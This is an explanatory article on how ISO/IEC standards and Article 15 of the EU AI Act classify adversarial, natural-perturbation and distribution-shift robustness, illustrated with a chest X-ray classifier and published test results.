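# How AI standards separate adversarial, natural-perturbation and distribution-shift robustness

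## What are the three kinds of robustness, and why does it matter which is which?

Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance when conditions differ from normal. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has changed or chosen to make the model produce a mistake. Robustness to natural perturbations concerns unintentional changes to an input, such as sensor noise, blur, bad weather or typing errors. Robustness to distribution shift concerns a difference between the population of inputs the model receives in use and the population it was trained on.

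Many researchers use only two categories. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of how European law treats robustness, follows the common practice of grouping noise and distribution shift as "natural robustness", separate from adversarial robustness. Neither noise nor shift needs an attacker, but they require different test data and calculations, and a developer can test a system thoroughly for one without testing for the other.

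A program that reads chest X-rays can lack all three kinds of robustness. Its developers trained it on thousands of images from one group of hospitals. The program is a classifier, which means that for each new image it returns a probability for every disease on a fixed list, such as pneumonia. Suppose it misses a case of pneumonia.

One possible cause is a natural perturbation, such as grain from a low radiation dose. Few X-ray photons reached the detector, and the grain hid the faint shadow that the diagnosis depended on. Another possible cause is distribution shift. The hospital may have bought a new scanner, or the program may have moved to a hospital that supplied none of its training images. Each image may then be clean, but the images as a whole differ from those used in training. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025)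 gives a new X-ray machine as its example of this. A third possible cause is an adversarial example. Someone with access to the image file may have slightly altered the pixel values, in a pattern computed to change the program's answer, without the radiologist noticing. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) found that a single pattern can work across many X-rays, so an attacker does not always need a new one for each patient.

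### The three formulas

The same notation describes all three kinds of robustness. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and y the correct diagnosis. The classifier f gives the answer f(x) for the image x. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong that answer is. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Developers usually train with a smoother version, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

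For adversarial robustness, let δ (delta) be a change to the image: a list of numbers, one for each pixel, which somebody adds to x to get the altered image x + δ. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The quantity of interest is the worst loss that any allowed change can produce:

worst-case loss = maximum of L(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The formula requires a choice of how to measure the size of a change. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and size means the largest change to any single pixel, then with ε = 0.02 each pixel can change by at most 2% of the full range. The formula also assumes that a change this small leaves the correct diagnosis, y, the same. It identifies the most damaging change within the limit, whether or not an attacker made it. Texts differ on whether an adversarial example must, by definition, involve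 an attacker.

For natural perturbations, the change δ is random. A noise model N describes how likely each change is, and the loss is an average over the changes that N produces:

average loss = mean of L(f(x + δ), y), over random δ drawn from N

N can describe blur or a brighter exposure as well as bell-curve noise. It can also depend on the image, as it should for a low-dose X-ray, where the grain varies with the density of the tissue. Choosing N is the hard part, because the average describes the hospital's real noise only as well as N does.

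A classifier can do well on an image by one of these measures and badly by the other. If a tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of an X-ray and the classifier errs on 20 of them, its average 0-or-1 loss is 0.02. But if even one of those 20 changes is no larger than ε, its worst-case loss is 1, the highest possible value. A classifier may also withstand every change up to a tiny ε and still fail under low-dose grain, because the grain alters the pixels by much more than ε.

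Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, set out the same contrast, but they write γ for the size limit and report the share of right answers under random change instead of the average loss. (In the example above, that share would be 98%.) They argue that the average view is closer to medical practice, where blur and poor exposure are common. One of their classifiers was right on 90.68% of clean images of bowel tissue. Its score fell to 40.20% under motion blur, and to 62.84% and 76.83% when brightness was changed in one direction and the other. This is a good argument where nobody has a motive to tamper, but the average is the wrong measure where somebody does, because an attacker does not choose changes at random.

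Distribution shift needs no δ at all. Let P be the population of images and correct diagnoses from which the training data came, and Q the population that the classifier meets in use. The comparison is between two ordinary averages:

loss on P = mean of L(f(x), y), over pairs (x, y) drawn from P

loss on Q = mean of L(f(x), y), over pairs (x, y) drawn from Q

If the loss on Q is close to the loss on P, the classifier is robust to this particular shift. An image from the new hospital shows a different patient, so there is no original to compare it with and no alteration whose size could be limited. A shift can occur even when every image looks ordinary, for instance because the new hospital treats older patients or sees far more pneumonia. The robustness result holds only for that Q, so a classifier that performs well at a second hospital may fail at a third.

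### How the label decides the test

Each formula needs a different kind of test. A tester estimates the average loss by drawing many random changes from N, running the classifier on the results and taking the mean loss; more draws give a more exact estimate. Comparing P with Q requires images from the new scanner or hospital and correct diagnoses for them, which means paying for doctors' time. The worst-case loss is harder to measure because nobody can try every possible δ, so testers search for a damaging one. A successful search shows that the weakness is real, but a failed search is only weak evidence of safety, because a better one might still succeed.

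Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, ran attacks and natural perturbations on the same four chest X-ray models, using a public collection of images from the US National Institutes of Health. Their two attacks needed no knowledge of a model's inner workings. One, called SPSA, makes small random changes to an image, reads the model's output after each, and estimates from the results which direction of change does most damage. The other, the Boundary Attack, starts with a change large enough to alter the answer and then shrinks it step by step for as long as the answer stays altered. For the natural perturbations they added random noise to every pixel, multiplied all the pixel values by a fixed factor to imitate a different exposure, and stretched the contrast. They scored each model by AUROC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are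 the scores at the strongest setting of each test:

| Model | Clean images | SPSA | Boundary Attack | Noise | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXWorld | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| X-WIN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| RadJEPA | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| I-JEPA | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

I-JEPA ranks last of the four on the Boundary Attack and on noise, but first on brightness and on contrast. A buyer therefore needs to know more than that a model was tested for "natural perturbations", because the choice of noise model can reverse the ranking.

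The figures should be treated with some caution because all four models are poor even on clean images, there were only 1,000 test images, and the Boundary Attack had just 80 tries per image, which is a modest effort for an attacker. The brightness and contrast changes imitate a new scanner, but every image came from the same collection, so how these models would do on another hospital's patients remains unknown. Another study, *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025), measured resistance to attacks and to natural variation separately on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images.

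### How the label decides the legal duty

The label also has legal consequences in the European Union. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the law's four levels of risk, which range from banned uses to uses that carry little or no risk. Most of the technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, or because it is a product that EU law already regulates or a safety component of one.

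The X-ray classifier is one of the regulated products. According to MDCG (2025), the group that coordinates medical device rules among EU countries, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if device law also requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing counts diagnostic imaging software among the products that usually need such an assessment.

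The requirements do not yet apply. In July 2026, EU lawmakers adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A reform of medical device law is under negotiation, and the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

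Article 15 of the Act sets robustness and cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems. Nolte and colleagues read the robustness duty as covering unintentional causes and the cybersecurity duty as covering deliberate ones. On that reading, the grainy image and the new scanner fall under robustness, while the crafted pixel change falls under cybersecurity.

The provider has the duty to comply. *Article 3*, in the unofficial copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the provider as the person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For the X-ray classifier, this would normally be the software company, not the hospital. The company has to answer for all three kinds of failure, but for different things in each. If the classifier fails on a grainy image, the natural question is whether the company tested it at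 the doses hospitals really use. If it fails on a new scanner, much will depend on whether the company designed the program for that machine. If it didn't, attention may turn to the hospital that connected the scanner. If it fails because someone deliberately altered the image, that person, outside both organisations, is also to blame, and the company has to show that it had taken reasonable steps against such an attack.

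### Who writes the standards, and what they do

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. The detail is to come from technical standards, which are voluntary documents that set terms, requirements and test methods. Under Article 40(1), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised European standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it meets the Act's requirements as far as the standard covers them. The presumption begins only after a further step, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, in which the Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal.

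The label also matters because a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. A company that follows a harmonised standard on robustness gains no such presumption for cybersecurity unless the standard also covers it. The European Commission listed the two separately in its request for standards, alongside items such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management.

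The request went to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has existed since 2021, is doing the work. Hallensleben (2025) reported that it had about 200 experts from some 25 countries and a separate working group for cybersecurity. That group is responsible for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard that went out for formal comment (the enquiry stage) in May 2026.

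The international counterpart is SC 42, the AI subcommittee of a joint committee run by two worldwide standards bodies, ISO and IEC. National bodies take part in both SC 42 and JTC 21. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, ILNAS, offers local companies a way to join either. CEN-CENELEC explains that JTC 21 adopts international texts where they suit its purpose and writes its own where European law requires something different. An ISO/IEC text gives no presumption of conformity by itself, and European adoption is not enough either, because the reference must also be published in the Official Journal.

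CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadlines for the European standards, first April 2025 and then August 2025. By October 2026, only one had been published, on quality management for providers of AI systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its publisher keeps up to date. The rest, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, were still in development.

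## How do the ISO/IEC texts sort the things a robust system must withstand?

ISO and IEC deal with robustness in six main texts. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 25059 lists the qualities a good AI system should have. The three parts of ISO/IEC 24029 cover testing neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI, including image classifiers. ISO/IEC 27090 covers security. ISO has published all of them except Part 3 of 24029, which is still a draft.

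None of the six texts divides robustness into adversarial, natural-perturbation and distribution-shift robustness. The older texts put everything under one definition, or give examples without grouping them by cause. The draft does divide robustness, but mainly by whether conditions fall inside or outside the system's domain of use, meaning the inputs and conditions its developers designed it for.

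### One definition for all circumstances

ISO/IEC 22989:2022 defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". ISO (2021) had already used this wording in 24029-1, the first part of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, and the draft of Part 3 repeats it. According to a note in the 2021 text, the document is mainly about input data, for example a change of domain, but the definition also covers hardware failure. Under this definition, a grainy X-ray, a new scanner, a tampered image file and a faulty processor all count as "circumstances".

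No system can meet this definition literally. If grain completely hides the shadow of pneumonia in an image, no classifier can recover it. Somebody has to choose which circumstances matter and how much loss of performance is acceptable. The test procedure in 24029-1 therefore begins with a statement of robustness goals, which determines what the testers will examine and measure.

The vocabulary standard has a separate term, resilience, for a system's ability to return quickly to working order after an incident. If a damaged file crashes the X-ray program and it restarts within ten seconds, the program is resilient but not robust to that file. If it misreads noisy images without crashing, resilience does not help, because there is no outage to recover from. The introduction to 24029-1 also lists robustness and resiliency as separate properties, alongside reliability, accuracy, safety, security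 and privacy. Although security was listed separately from the start, the definition of robustness covers "any circumstances" and so does not exclude attacks.

### A list of circumstances in the quality model

ISO (2023) gave more detail in 25059, a quality model for AI systems. A quality model divides broad characteristics, such as reliability and usability, into narrower ones that a buyer can write requirements for and a developer can measure. ISO/IEC 25059 extends ISO's general model for software and adds robustness under reliability.

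The definition also changes slightly. A robust system is now one that maintains its "functional correctness", the degree to which it gives correct results with the precision its users need. ISO adds that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in every circumstance. So a classifier that is right on 90% of clean images and 89% of noisy ones is robust to that noise, despite its many mistakes. ISO also warns of a possible trade-off between robustness and functional correctness, so making a classifier more robust may reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

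The clause on robustness then lists the circumstances:

- data inputs that are unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid;
- external interference;
- environmental conditions, which in ISO's wording encompass generalisation, resilience and reliability;
- attributes that bear on whether the system operates properly, as its developers intended.

The clause lists adversarial inputs as one of four types of difficult data, but it has no specific term for distribution shift or natural perturbations. "Unseen" comes closest to distribution shift, but it also covers nearly every image that a classifier receives in use, including the next patient's X-ray from the same scanner. A tester could classify a natural perturbation such as a grainy image under invalid data, interference or environmental conditions, and the clause does not specify which.

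The entries are also different kinds of thing. Invalid data is an input and interference is a cause, but generalisation and resilience are abilities of the system, not things it must withstand. The list puts resilience under robustness, although it is a separate term in the vocabulary standard. It also puts reliability under robustness, although robustness is a branch of reliability in the same model. The list is a useful reminder for someone planning tests, but it is not a classification, because one failure can fit several entries.

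Functional adaptability, another branch of the model, is a different way to handle distribution shift. It covers systems that adjust to a changing environment, either by learning from new data or, in ISO's example, by switching between classification models. An X-ray program that loads a different classifier when it detects a new scanner is adaptable in this sense. Its overall performance may hold steady even though neither classifier would work well on both scanners.

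CEN and ISO voted in parallel on a draft second edition from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. The European version, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), keeps a clause on robustness. The main changes listed in its foreword are a model for AI services, a branch for environmental sustainability, and alignment with newer editions of the general software models. The draft's introduction presents cybersecurity as part of the quality models and mentions "resistance" and "recoverability" among the relevant qualities. ISO lists the draft at the close-of-voting stage, so the 2023 edition is still in force.

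### Methods instead of threats

The 2021 overview, 24029-1, is a technical report, a type of ISO document that gives information and sets no requirements. ISO sorts the ways of gathering evidence in it, and says much less about sorting the things that go wrong. There are three groups of methods:

- Statistical methods run the system on chosen datasets and calculate a score, such as the share of noisy X-rays that a classifier reads correctly.
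- Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a property holds over a whole region of possible inputs.
- Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, for example a trial in a working hospital.

Statistical and empirical methods both involve watching the system work. ISO separates them because another tester can repeat a statistical measurement on the same data and get the same figure, whereas empirical methods rely on expert opinion, which may differ from one trial to the next. It advises testers to combine the two in most cases.

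This grouping does not separate the three kinds of robustness, since a statistical test can use noisy images, attacked images or images from another hospital. The report's six-step procedure does not require testers to record a cause either. They state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, they return to whichever earlier step needs changing. Testers choose the threats in the first two steps, when they set the goals and pick the data ranges and unusual cases.

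In a separate passage on adversarial examples, ISO describes systems that rely heavily on deep neural networks as having "built-in malfunctions", which these examples expose. Known countermeasures work only up to a point, but if testers find a malfunction in advance, the system can raise an alarm when a matching input arrives. The report's advice on test data also mentions adversarial examples among inputs that explore the extremes of a domain, so testers can use them as well as attackers.

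The nearest thing to a list of threats is Annex A, "Data perturbation". The contents list from ISO (2021) shows seven perturbations for images:

| Heading in Annex A | What happens to the image |
|---|---|
| Homogeneous noising | Noise of the same kind affects the whole picture |
| Brightening | The picture becomes lighter |
| Vibration and rotation | The camera or the object shakes or turns |
| Atmospheric turbulence | Moving air distorts the view |
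| Blurring | Edges and fine detail lose sharpness |
| Blooming | Light from a very bright spot spills into neighbouring pixels |
| Smear | A bright source leaves a streak across the picture |

All seven can happen without an attacker. The annex's two categories for sound are both attacks, one using audible frequencies and the other using ultrasound, which people cannot hear but some microphones pick up. The annex therefore groups perturbations by type of data and puts accidents and attacks under one title. It has no heading for ordinary background noise in a recording, or for attacks on images, although the body of the report discusses attacks on object recognition. It also has no heading for distribution shift, which can occur without altering any existing image or recording.

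### A region of inputs, whoever caused the change

Part 2, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), covers formal methods. ISO's committee prepared the text with the European committee, JTC 21. In a formal check, the analyst describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement in mathematical terms, and then uses software to look for a proof. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

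A proof must state precisely which inputs it covers, so the standard is built around the domain, which is the set of possible inputs to a network, described by attributes of the environment. In ISO's example, the domain of a program that captures faces might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face normally visible. Attributes can also be non-numerical, such as the words in a sentence.

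A domain is bounded if it contains a finite number of objects. Colour images with n pixels form a bounded domain when each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, because there are then at most 256³ⁿ possible images. The set of all valid English sentences is infinite, so it is unbounded. ISO recommends that a robustness specification bound the attributes, for instance by setting a maximum sentence length.

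The standard then defines four properties of a network:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. ISO adds in a note that a more sensitive network is less likely to react to an informative change, which looks like a slip for "more likely".
- Relevance is a ranking of the inputs by their effect on the output. It could show, for example, whether a diagnosis depended on the lung or on a label in the corner of the X-ray.
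- Reachability concerns an AI agent, a system that acts on its surroundings, and whether it can get into a particular set of states. For a delivery robot, one such state might be standing in the middle of a road.

None of these definitions specifies a cause. ISO says that conditions in the domain can change "naturally or adversarially", but it doesn't use that distinction to define the properties. Both of its examples of changing conditions are natural. In a medical scan, the patient may lie at a slightly different angle, the room's lighting may change, or image processing may add noise. A self-driving car encounters changes in weather, pollution and light.

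A small formula shows why a proof can ignore the cause. Let x be an image that the classifier f reads correctly, and let R(x) be the set of all images that result from rotating x by up to 5 degrees. The classifier is stable over this set if

f(x′) = f(x), for every x′ in R(x)

If the analyst proves this, no rotation of up to 5 degrees can change the answer, whether a technician positioned the patient crookedly or someone turned the file on purpose. The word "every" also makes this a worst-case test, like the one for adversarial robustness, so a single failing rotation disproves the property.

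The guarantee is also what ISO calls a local property, so it holds for one image and its rotations but not for the next patient's image. A global property would hold for all possible inputs, but it is harder to state when the inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. ISO considers global properties more practical in fields such as air traffic collision avoidance, where each input has its own meaning. A proof about rotation also gives no protection against an attacker who makes crafted changes to the pixel values instead. A network can be stable and still wrong, so the person applying the criterion needs to know the correct answer beforehand.

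This standard has no separate term for distribution shift. ISO treats a network as capable of its task only on appropriate inputs, and recommends that training data represent the data expected in use. If a hospital's new scanner produced quite different images, the training data would no longer represent the data in use. The hospital could then describe a new domain and check the network on it, but the original proof would not cover the new images.

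### The draft's division: inside or outside the domain

Part 3, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, is the first of these texts to divide robustness itself. It covers statistical methods and is a Draft International Standard (DIS) dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025). ISO (2026) assigns it to SC 42's working group 3, which deals with trustworthiness. The draft was open for comment in Greece from 2 February to 27 March 2026 (ISO, 2026), and the international vote closed on 28 April. ISO lists it at stage 40.60, "close of voting", so the wording may still change before approval and publication. Some section numbers in the Greek copy do not match the draft's own cross-references, so section titles are a safer guide.

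The division is in the clause "Robustness properties measurable using statistical methods". It keeps the definition with "any circumstances" but describes it as a general goal with several related properties behind it. As in Part 2, the domain is a region of the possible inputs, but here it becomes a dividing line:

- In-domain robustness is how a network behaves under special conditions that can occur within its intended domain of use, including outliers and rare events.
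- Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how a system behaves with inputs or other conditions that typically occur outside that domain. It also covers data that is distributed differently.

ISO explains both with a speech recogniser designed for German as people speak it in Germany. In-domain robustness covers distant background voices, hiss from a cheap microphone and corrupted audio files. It also covers words that can cause trouble even in a clean recording, such as rare words, or English technical terms that may be a normal part of German vocabulary but sound unlike most German words. In-domain robustness is therefore wider than robustness to natural perturbations, because it also includes clean but unusual inputs.

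Austrian German is the main example of OOD robustness, since its words and pronunciation differ from those used in Germany. Users can learn from a test on Austrian speakers what to expect if they use the recogniser in Austria, but the test does not mean that the recogniser is designed for those speakers. A tester can examine one other domain, such as Austrian German, or several, such as Austrian and Swiss German. The widest test would cover every form of German outside the intended domain, including those spoken in Belgium, Luxembourg, Liechtenstein and German-speaking communities elsewhere.

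The last example involves no unfamiliar speech at all. Suppose the intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, but in use 80% of the speakers are men. The recogniser may understand each speaker exactly as well as before, and its overall score can still change. If it gets 94% of words right for men and 86% for women (figures invented for illustration), and everyone speaks equally often, the scores are:

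equal numbers: 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 86 = 90%

80% men: 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 86 = 92.4%

80% women: 0.2 × 94 + 0.8 × 86 = 87.6%

ISO counts such a difference in observed performance as a robustness concern. Here the move to 80% men raises the overall score, so a buyer who saw only that figure might miss how poorly the recogniser works for women.

How a failure is classified depends on how the developer describes the intended domain. If the maker of the X-ray classifier includes low-dose images in that domain, a failure on a grainy low-dose image is a matter of in-domain robustness; otherwise, it is a matter of OOD robustness. A failure on images from a new scanner could likewise be classified either way.

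#### Where attacks and shifts go

The draft adds adversarial robustness in the subclause "In-domain robustness assessment", which states that in-domain robustness includes it. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep outputs correct when faced with adversarial examples, which ISO describes as inputs with slight perturbations designed to make the network respond incorrectly. The word "designed" implies intent but not necessarily malice, since the designer could be a tester. The draft doesn't explain why it counts adversarial robustness as in-domain, but a likely reason is that a slightly altered X-ray still looks like an ordinary X-ray from the right scanner, and so appears to belong to the domain.

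Natural perturbations have no matching definition. They appear as examples of in-domain conditions, and again in the draft's advice on tests, which mentions weather in images, background noise in speech and power-line noise in heart recordings.

Distribution-shift robustness does have a definition. It is a statistical measure of how well a model generalises to data from a different distribution than its training data. ISO has in mind especially cases that break the usual assumption of machine learning, that training examples and examples met in use are independent draws from one population. The draft names three sources of shift:

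- synthetic shifts, such as a reduction in image clarity;
- natural shifts, such as small changes in pixel intensity from natural effects;
- other real-world changes in the environment where the system works.

The first two could be mistaken for ordinary noise, and the definition appears under the in-domain heading even though OOD robustness also covers differently distributed data. OOD robustness is also judged against the domain the developer intended, while distribution-shift robustness is judged against the training data. For example, a company may intend its X-ray classifier for children and adults but train it almost entirely on adults. Children's X-rays are then within the intended domain but still a shift from the training data.

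#### What the tester has to write down

The draft requires an organisation to document the intended domain and its attributes, and to state whether it is testing in-domain or OOD robustness. For an in-domain test, it must define which circumstances count as atypical. For an OOD test, it must either name the other domains or define the atypical circumstances. Where the test method calls for it, the organisation also specifies how the system should respond. This requirement reuses stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability from Part 2, in slightly different wording. For instance, a developer may expect the answer to stay the same under noise, or to change only within a set limit.

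None of these items is the cause of the change. An organisation that tests against an attack will describe the perturbation, but it need not record whether it treats the result as evidence about accidents or attackers.

ISO distinguishes performance analysis from robustness assessment by the purpose of the test. A developer who compares a classifier's scores on men and on women to understand and improve its ordinary performance is doing performance analysis. The comparison is a robustness assessment when the aim is to learn how the system responds to an undesirable condition. The calculation can be identical, so a reader of a test report can't always tell from the figures alone which one the developer carried out.

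Elsewhere the draft describes two ways to find the conditions worth testing. The top-down method breaks the domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. The bottom-up method starts with failures in real use and may uncover types of perturbation nobody had thought of. Testers must examine perturbations one at a time where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, since a system that handles a dim image may fail when the image is also blurred.

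Some of the dangers come from changes to the system itself. When engineers adapt a network to particular hardware, they may reduce the precision of its arithmetic, which may change its answer to an input it once handled well. The draft recommends statistical tests for such changes. If a network goes on learning in use, its operator must test it on the earlier data distribution as well as the updated one. Neither case fits neatly into the three kinds of robustness, because the model changes even if the inputs do not.

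ISO also accepts that people can provide part of a system's robustness. For example, an X-ray program might detect that an image comes from an unfamiliar scanner and pass it to a radiologist without giving a diagnosis. Testers would then measure how reliably the program detects such images. The draft also sets out measures and thresholds for most of these approaches.

### A separate text for attacks

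ISO/IEC 27090 also covers attacks, but it comes from another committee, SC 27, which handles information security. ISO published it on 14 October 2026, after issuing the final draft in June under SC 27's working group on security controls and services (ISO, 2026). The standard informs organisations that develop or use AI about security threats specific to AI systems, the possible consequences of those threats over a system's life, and ways to detect and reduce them.

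IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary on the standard, counts at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. One is evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input to mislead the model, as with the tampered X-ray. Another is poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data or the model. Poisoning can ruin a system's performance without any change to the inputs it later receives, so it falls outside the usual definition of an adversarial example.

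Other threats on the list have little to do with robustness. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In model stealing, the attacker copies the model. Neither attack has to change the classifier's diagnoses.

IsecT criticises SC 27's standard, 27090, for largely disregarding natural and accidental causes, such as design flaws, bugs and power problems. This separates adversarial robustness fairly cleanly from the other two kinds, since 27090 covers the tampered X-ray but not the grainy one or the new scanner. However, SC 42's draft on robustness also covers attacks. It treats the tampered X-ray as a matter of in-domain robustness, while 27090 treats it as evasion. A developer could sensibly use both, the draft to measure how often the classifier fails under attack and 27090 to decide how to detect and limit attacks.

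SC 27 has another project, still at an early stage, which ISO describes as an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, with uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. In security testing, attack potential rates what an attack requires, such as time, skill and equipment. Such a table could distinguish between two pixel changes of equal size if one takes an expert several weeks and the other takes a beginner an afternoon. The formula for adversarial robustness treats them alike because it limits only the size of the change.

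The table below shows how each text handles the three kinds. "Merged" means the text covers a kind only as part of something wider.

| Text | Adversarial | Natural perturbation | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 (definition) | Merged into "any circumstances" | Merged into "any circumstances" | Merged into "any circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Named, as a type of data input | Merged into invalid data, interference and environmental conditions | Merged into unseen data and generalisation |
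| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 | Named, in the main text and as sound attacks in Annex A | Named, through seven image perturbations in Annex A | Named only in a note, as "domain change" |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 | Merged with natural change in the four properties | Merged with adversarial change in the four properties | Missing as a separate term |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (draft, December 2025) | Named, inside in-domain robustness | Merged into in-domain robustness, with examples | Named, with a definition that overlaps OOD robustness |
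| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | Named, as evasion | Missing | Missing |

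## What does Article 15 of the AI Act require, and where does it put each kind?

Article 15 of the AI Act sorts failures largely by whether someone caused them on purpose. One paragraph covers errors and faults, and another covers attacks. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing instead groups a noisy image and a tampered one under in-domain robustness. The Act defines neither "robustness" nor "cybersecurity", so their meaning has to come from the article's wording and from the recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

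The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the full text, which has not changed since 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 10, 11 and 17, but not Article 15.

### What the five paragraphs require

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life. Recital 74, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

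A tester needs more detail than Paragraph 1 gives. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists what a robustness claim has to specify: the model or system under test, the behaviour it must maintain, the lowest acceptable result and the test conditions. For the X-ray classifier, a complete claim might be that it finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases in images taken at half the usual dose. Paragraph 1 sets neither the 90% minimum nor the half dose, so the company must choose both or take them from a standard.

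Consistency is a separate requirement. Suppose that 85% accuracy is appropriate for a classifier, and that its accuracy falls from 93% when the company starts selling it to 86% three years later. The level is still appropriate, but the performance is hardly consistent. The Act gives no figure for how much performance may vary.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. The end of recital 74, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, also concerns benchmarks and metrology, the science of measurement. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act leaves open what an appropriate benchmark is and who should create or maintain it. Paragraph 2 doesn't mention cybersecurity, although "any other relevant performance metrics" may be broad enough to include it. Of the two benchmarks that Tamponi and colleagues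 mention, WILDS fits paragraph 2 easily because it tests distribution shift. It is less certain that RobustBench fits, because it compares models under attack and resistance to attacks may belong to cybersecurity.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. It doesn't cover robustness, but Article 13 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that buyers can expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. For the X-ray program, those circumstances might include very low doses or particular scanners.

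#### Errors, faults and feedback loops

Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. In medical imaging, an error could be a technician marking the left side of an X-ray as the right. A fault could be part of a detector that stops working. An inconsistency could be two hospital systems storing images by opposite conventions, so that bone appears white in one and black in the other.

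*Recital 75* of the AI Act adds "unexpected situations" to the list. It also describes mechanisms that let a system stop safely when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside predetermined boundaries. Article 15(4) allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans.

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives an example in its non-binding guide to robustness. A program ranks employees for promotion using several databases, any of which may fail to supply a person's records. The agency's solution is for the program to flag everyone with less information than average, so that staff can fill the gap, and to produce a second ranking that uses estimates for the missing data. Neither measure makes the underlying model better at judging incomplete records. Robustness in paragraph 4 is therefore a property of the whole system, and a company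 can improve it without retraining the model, for example by having the X-ray program decline to read an image that is too grainy.

The last part of paragraph 4 applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose that an X-ray program keeps learning from the pneumonia cases it finds. Of 100 patients with pneumonia, 80 have the usual pattern and 20 an unusual one, and the program finds 90% of the usual cases and half of the unusual ones:

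usual cases found: 0.9 × 80 = 72

unusual cases found: 0.5 × 20 = 10

unusual share of the new training cases: 10 / (72 + 10) ≈ 12%

The unusual pattern made up 20% of the real cases but only 12% of the new training examples, so the program may become worse at finding it. If it does, it will find fewer such cases to learn from, and their share of the training examples may fall again.

#### Attacks

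Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. AI Act Explorer's *Recital 76* refers to malicious third parties, a narrower group. A researcher who tampers with a hospital's images without permission, only to demonstrate a weakness, is unauthorised but not malicious. The article's wording covers that researcher and should prevail over the recital.

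The paragraph then lists the AI-specific vulnerabilities that providers must address "where appropriate":

- Data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data, for example by labelling pneumonia cases as healthy.
- Model poisoning, in which someone tampers with a ready-made component that the company uses in training.
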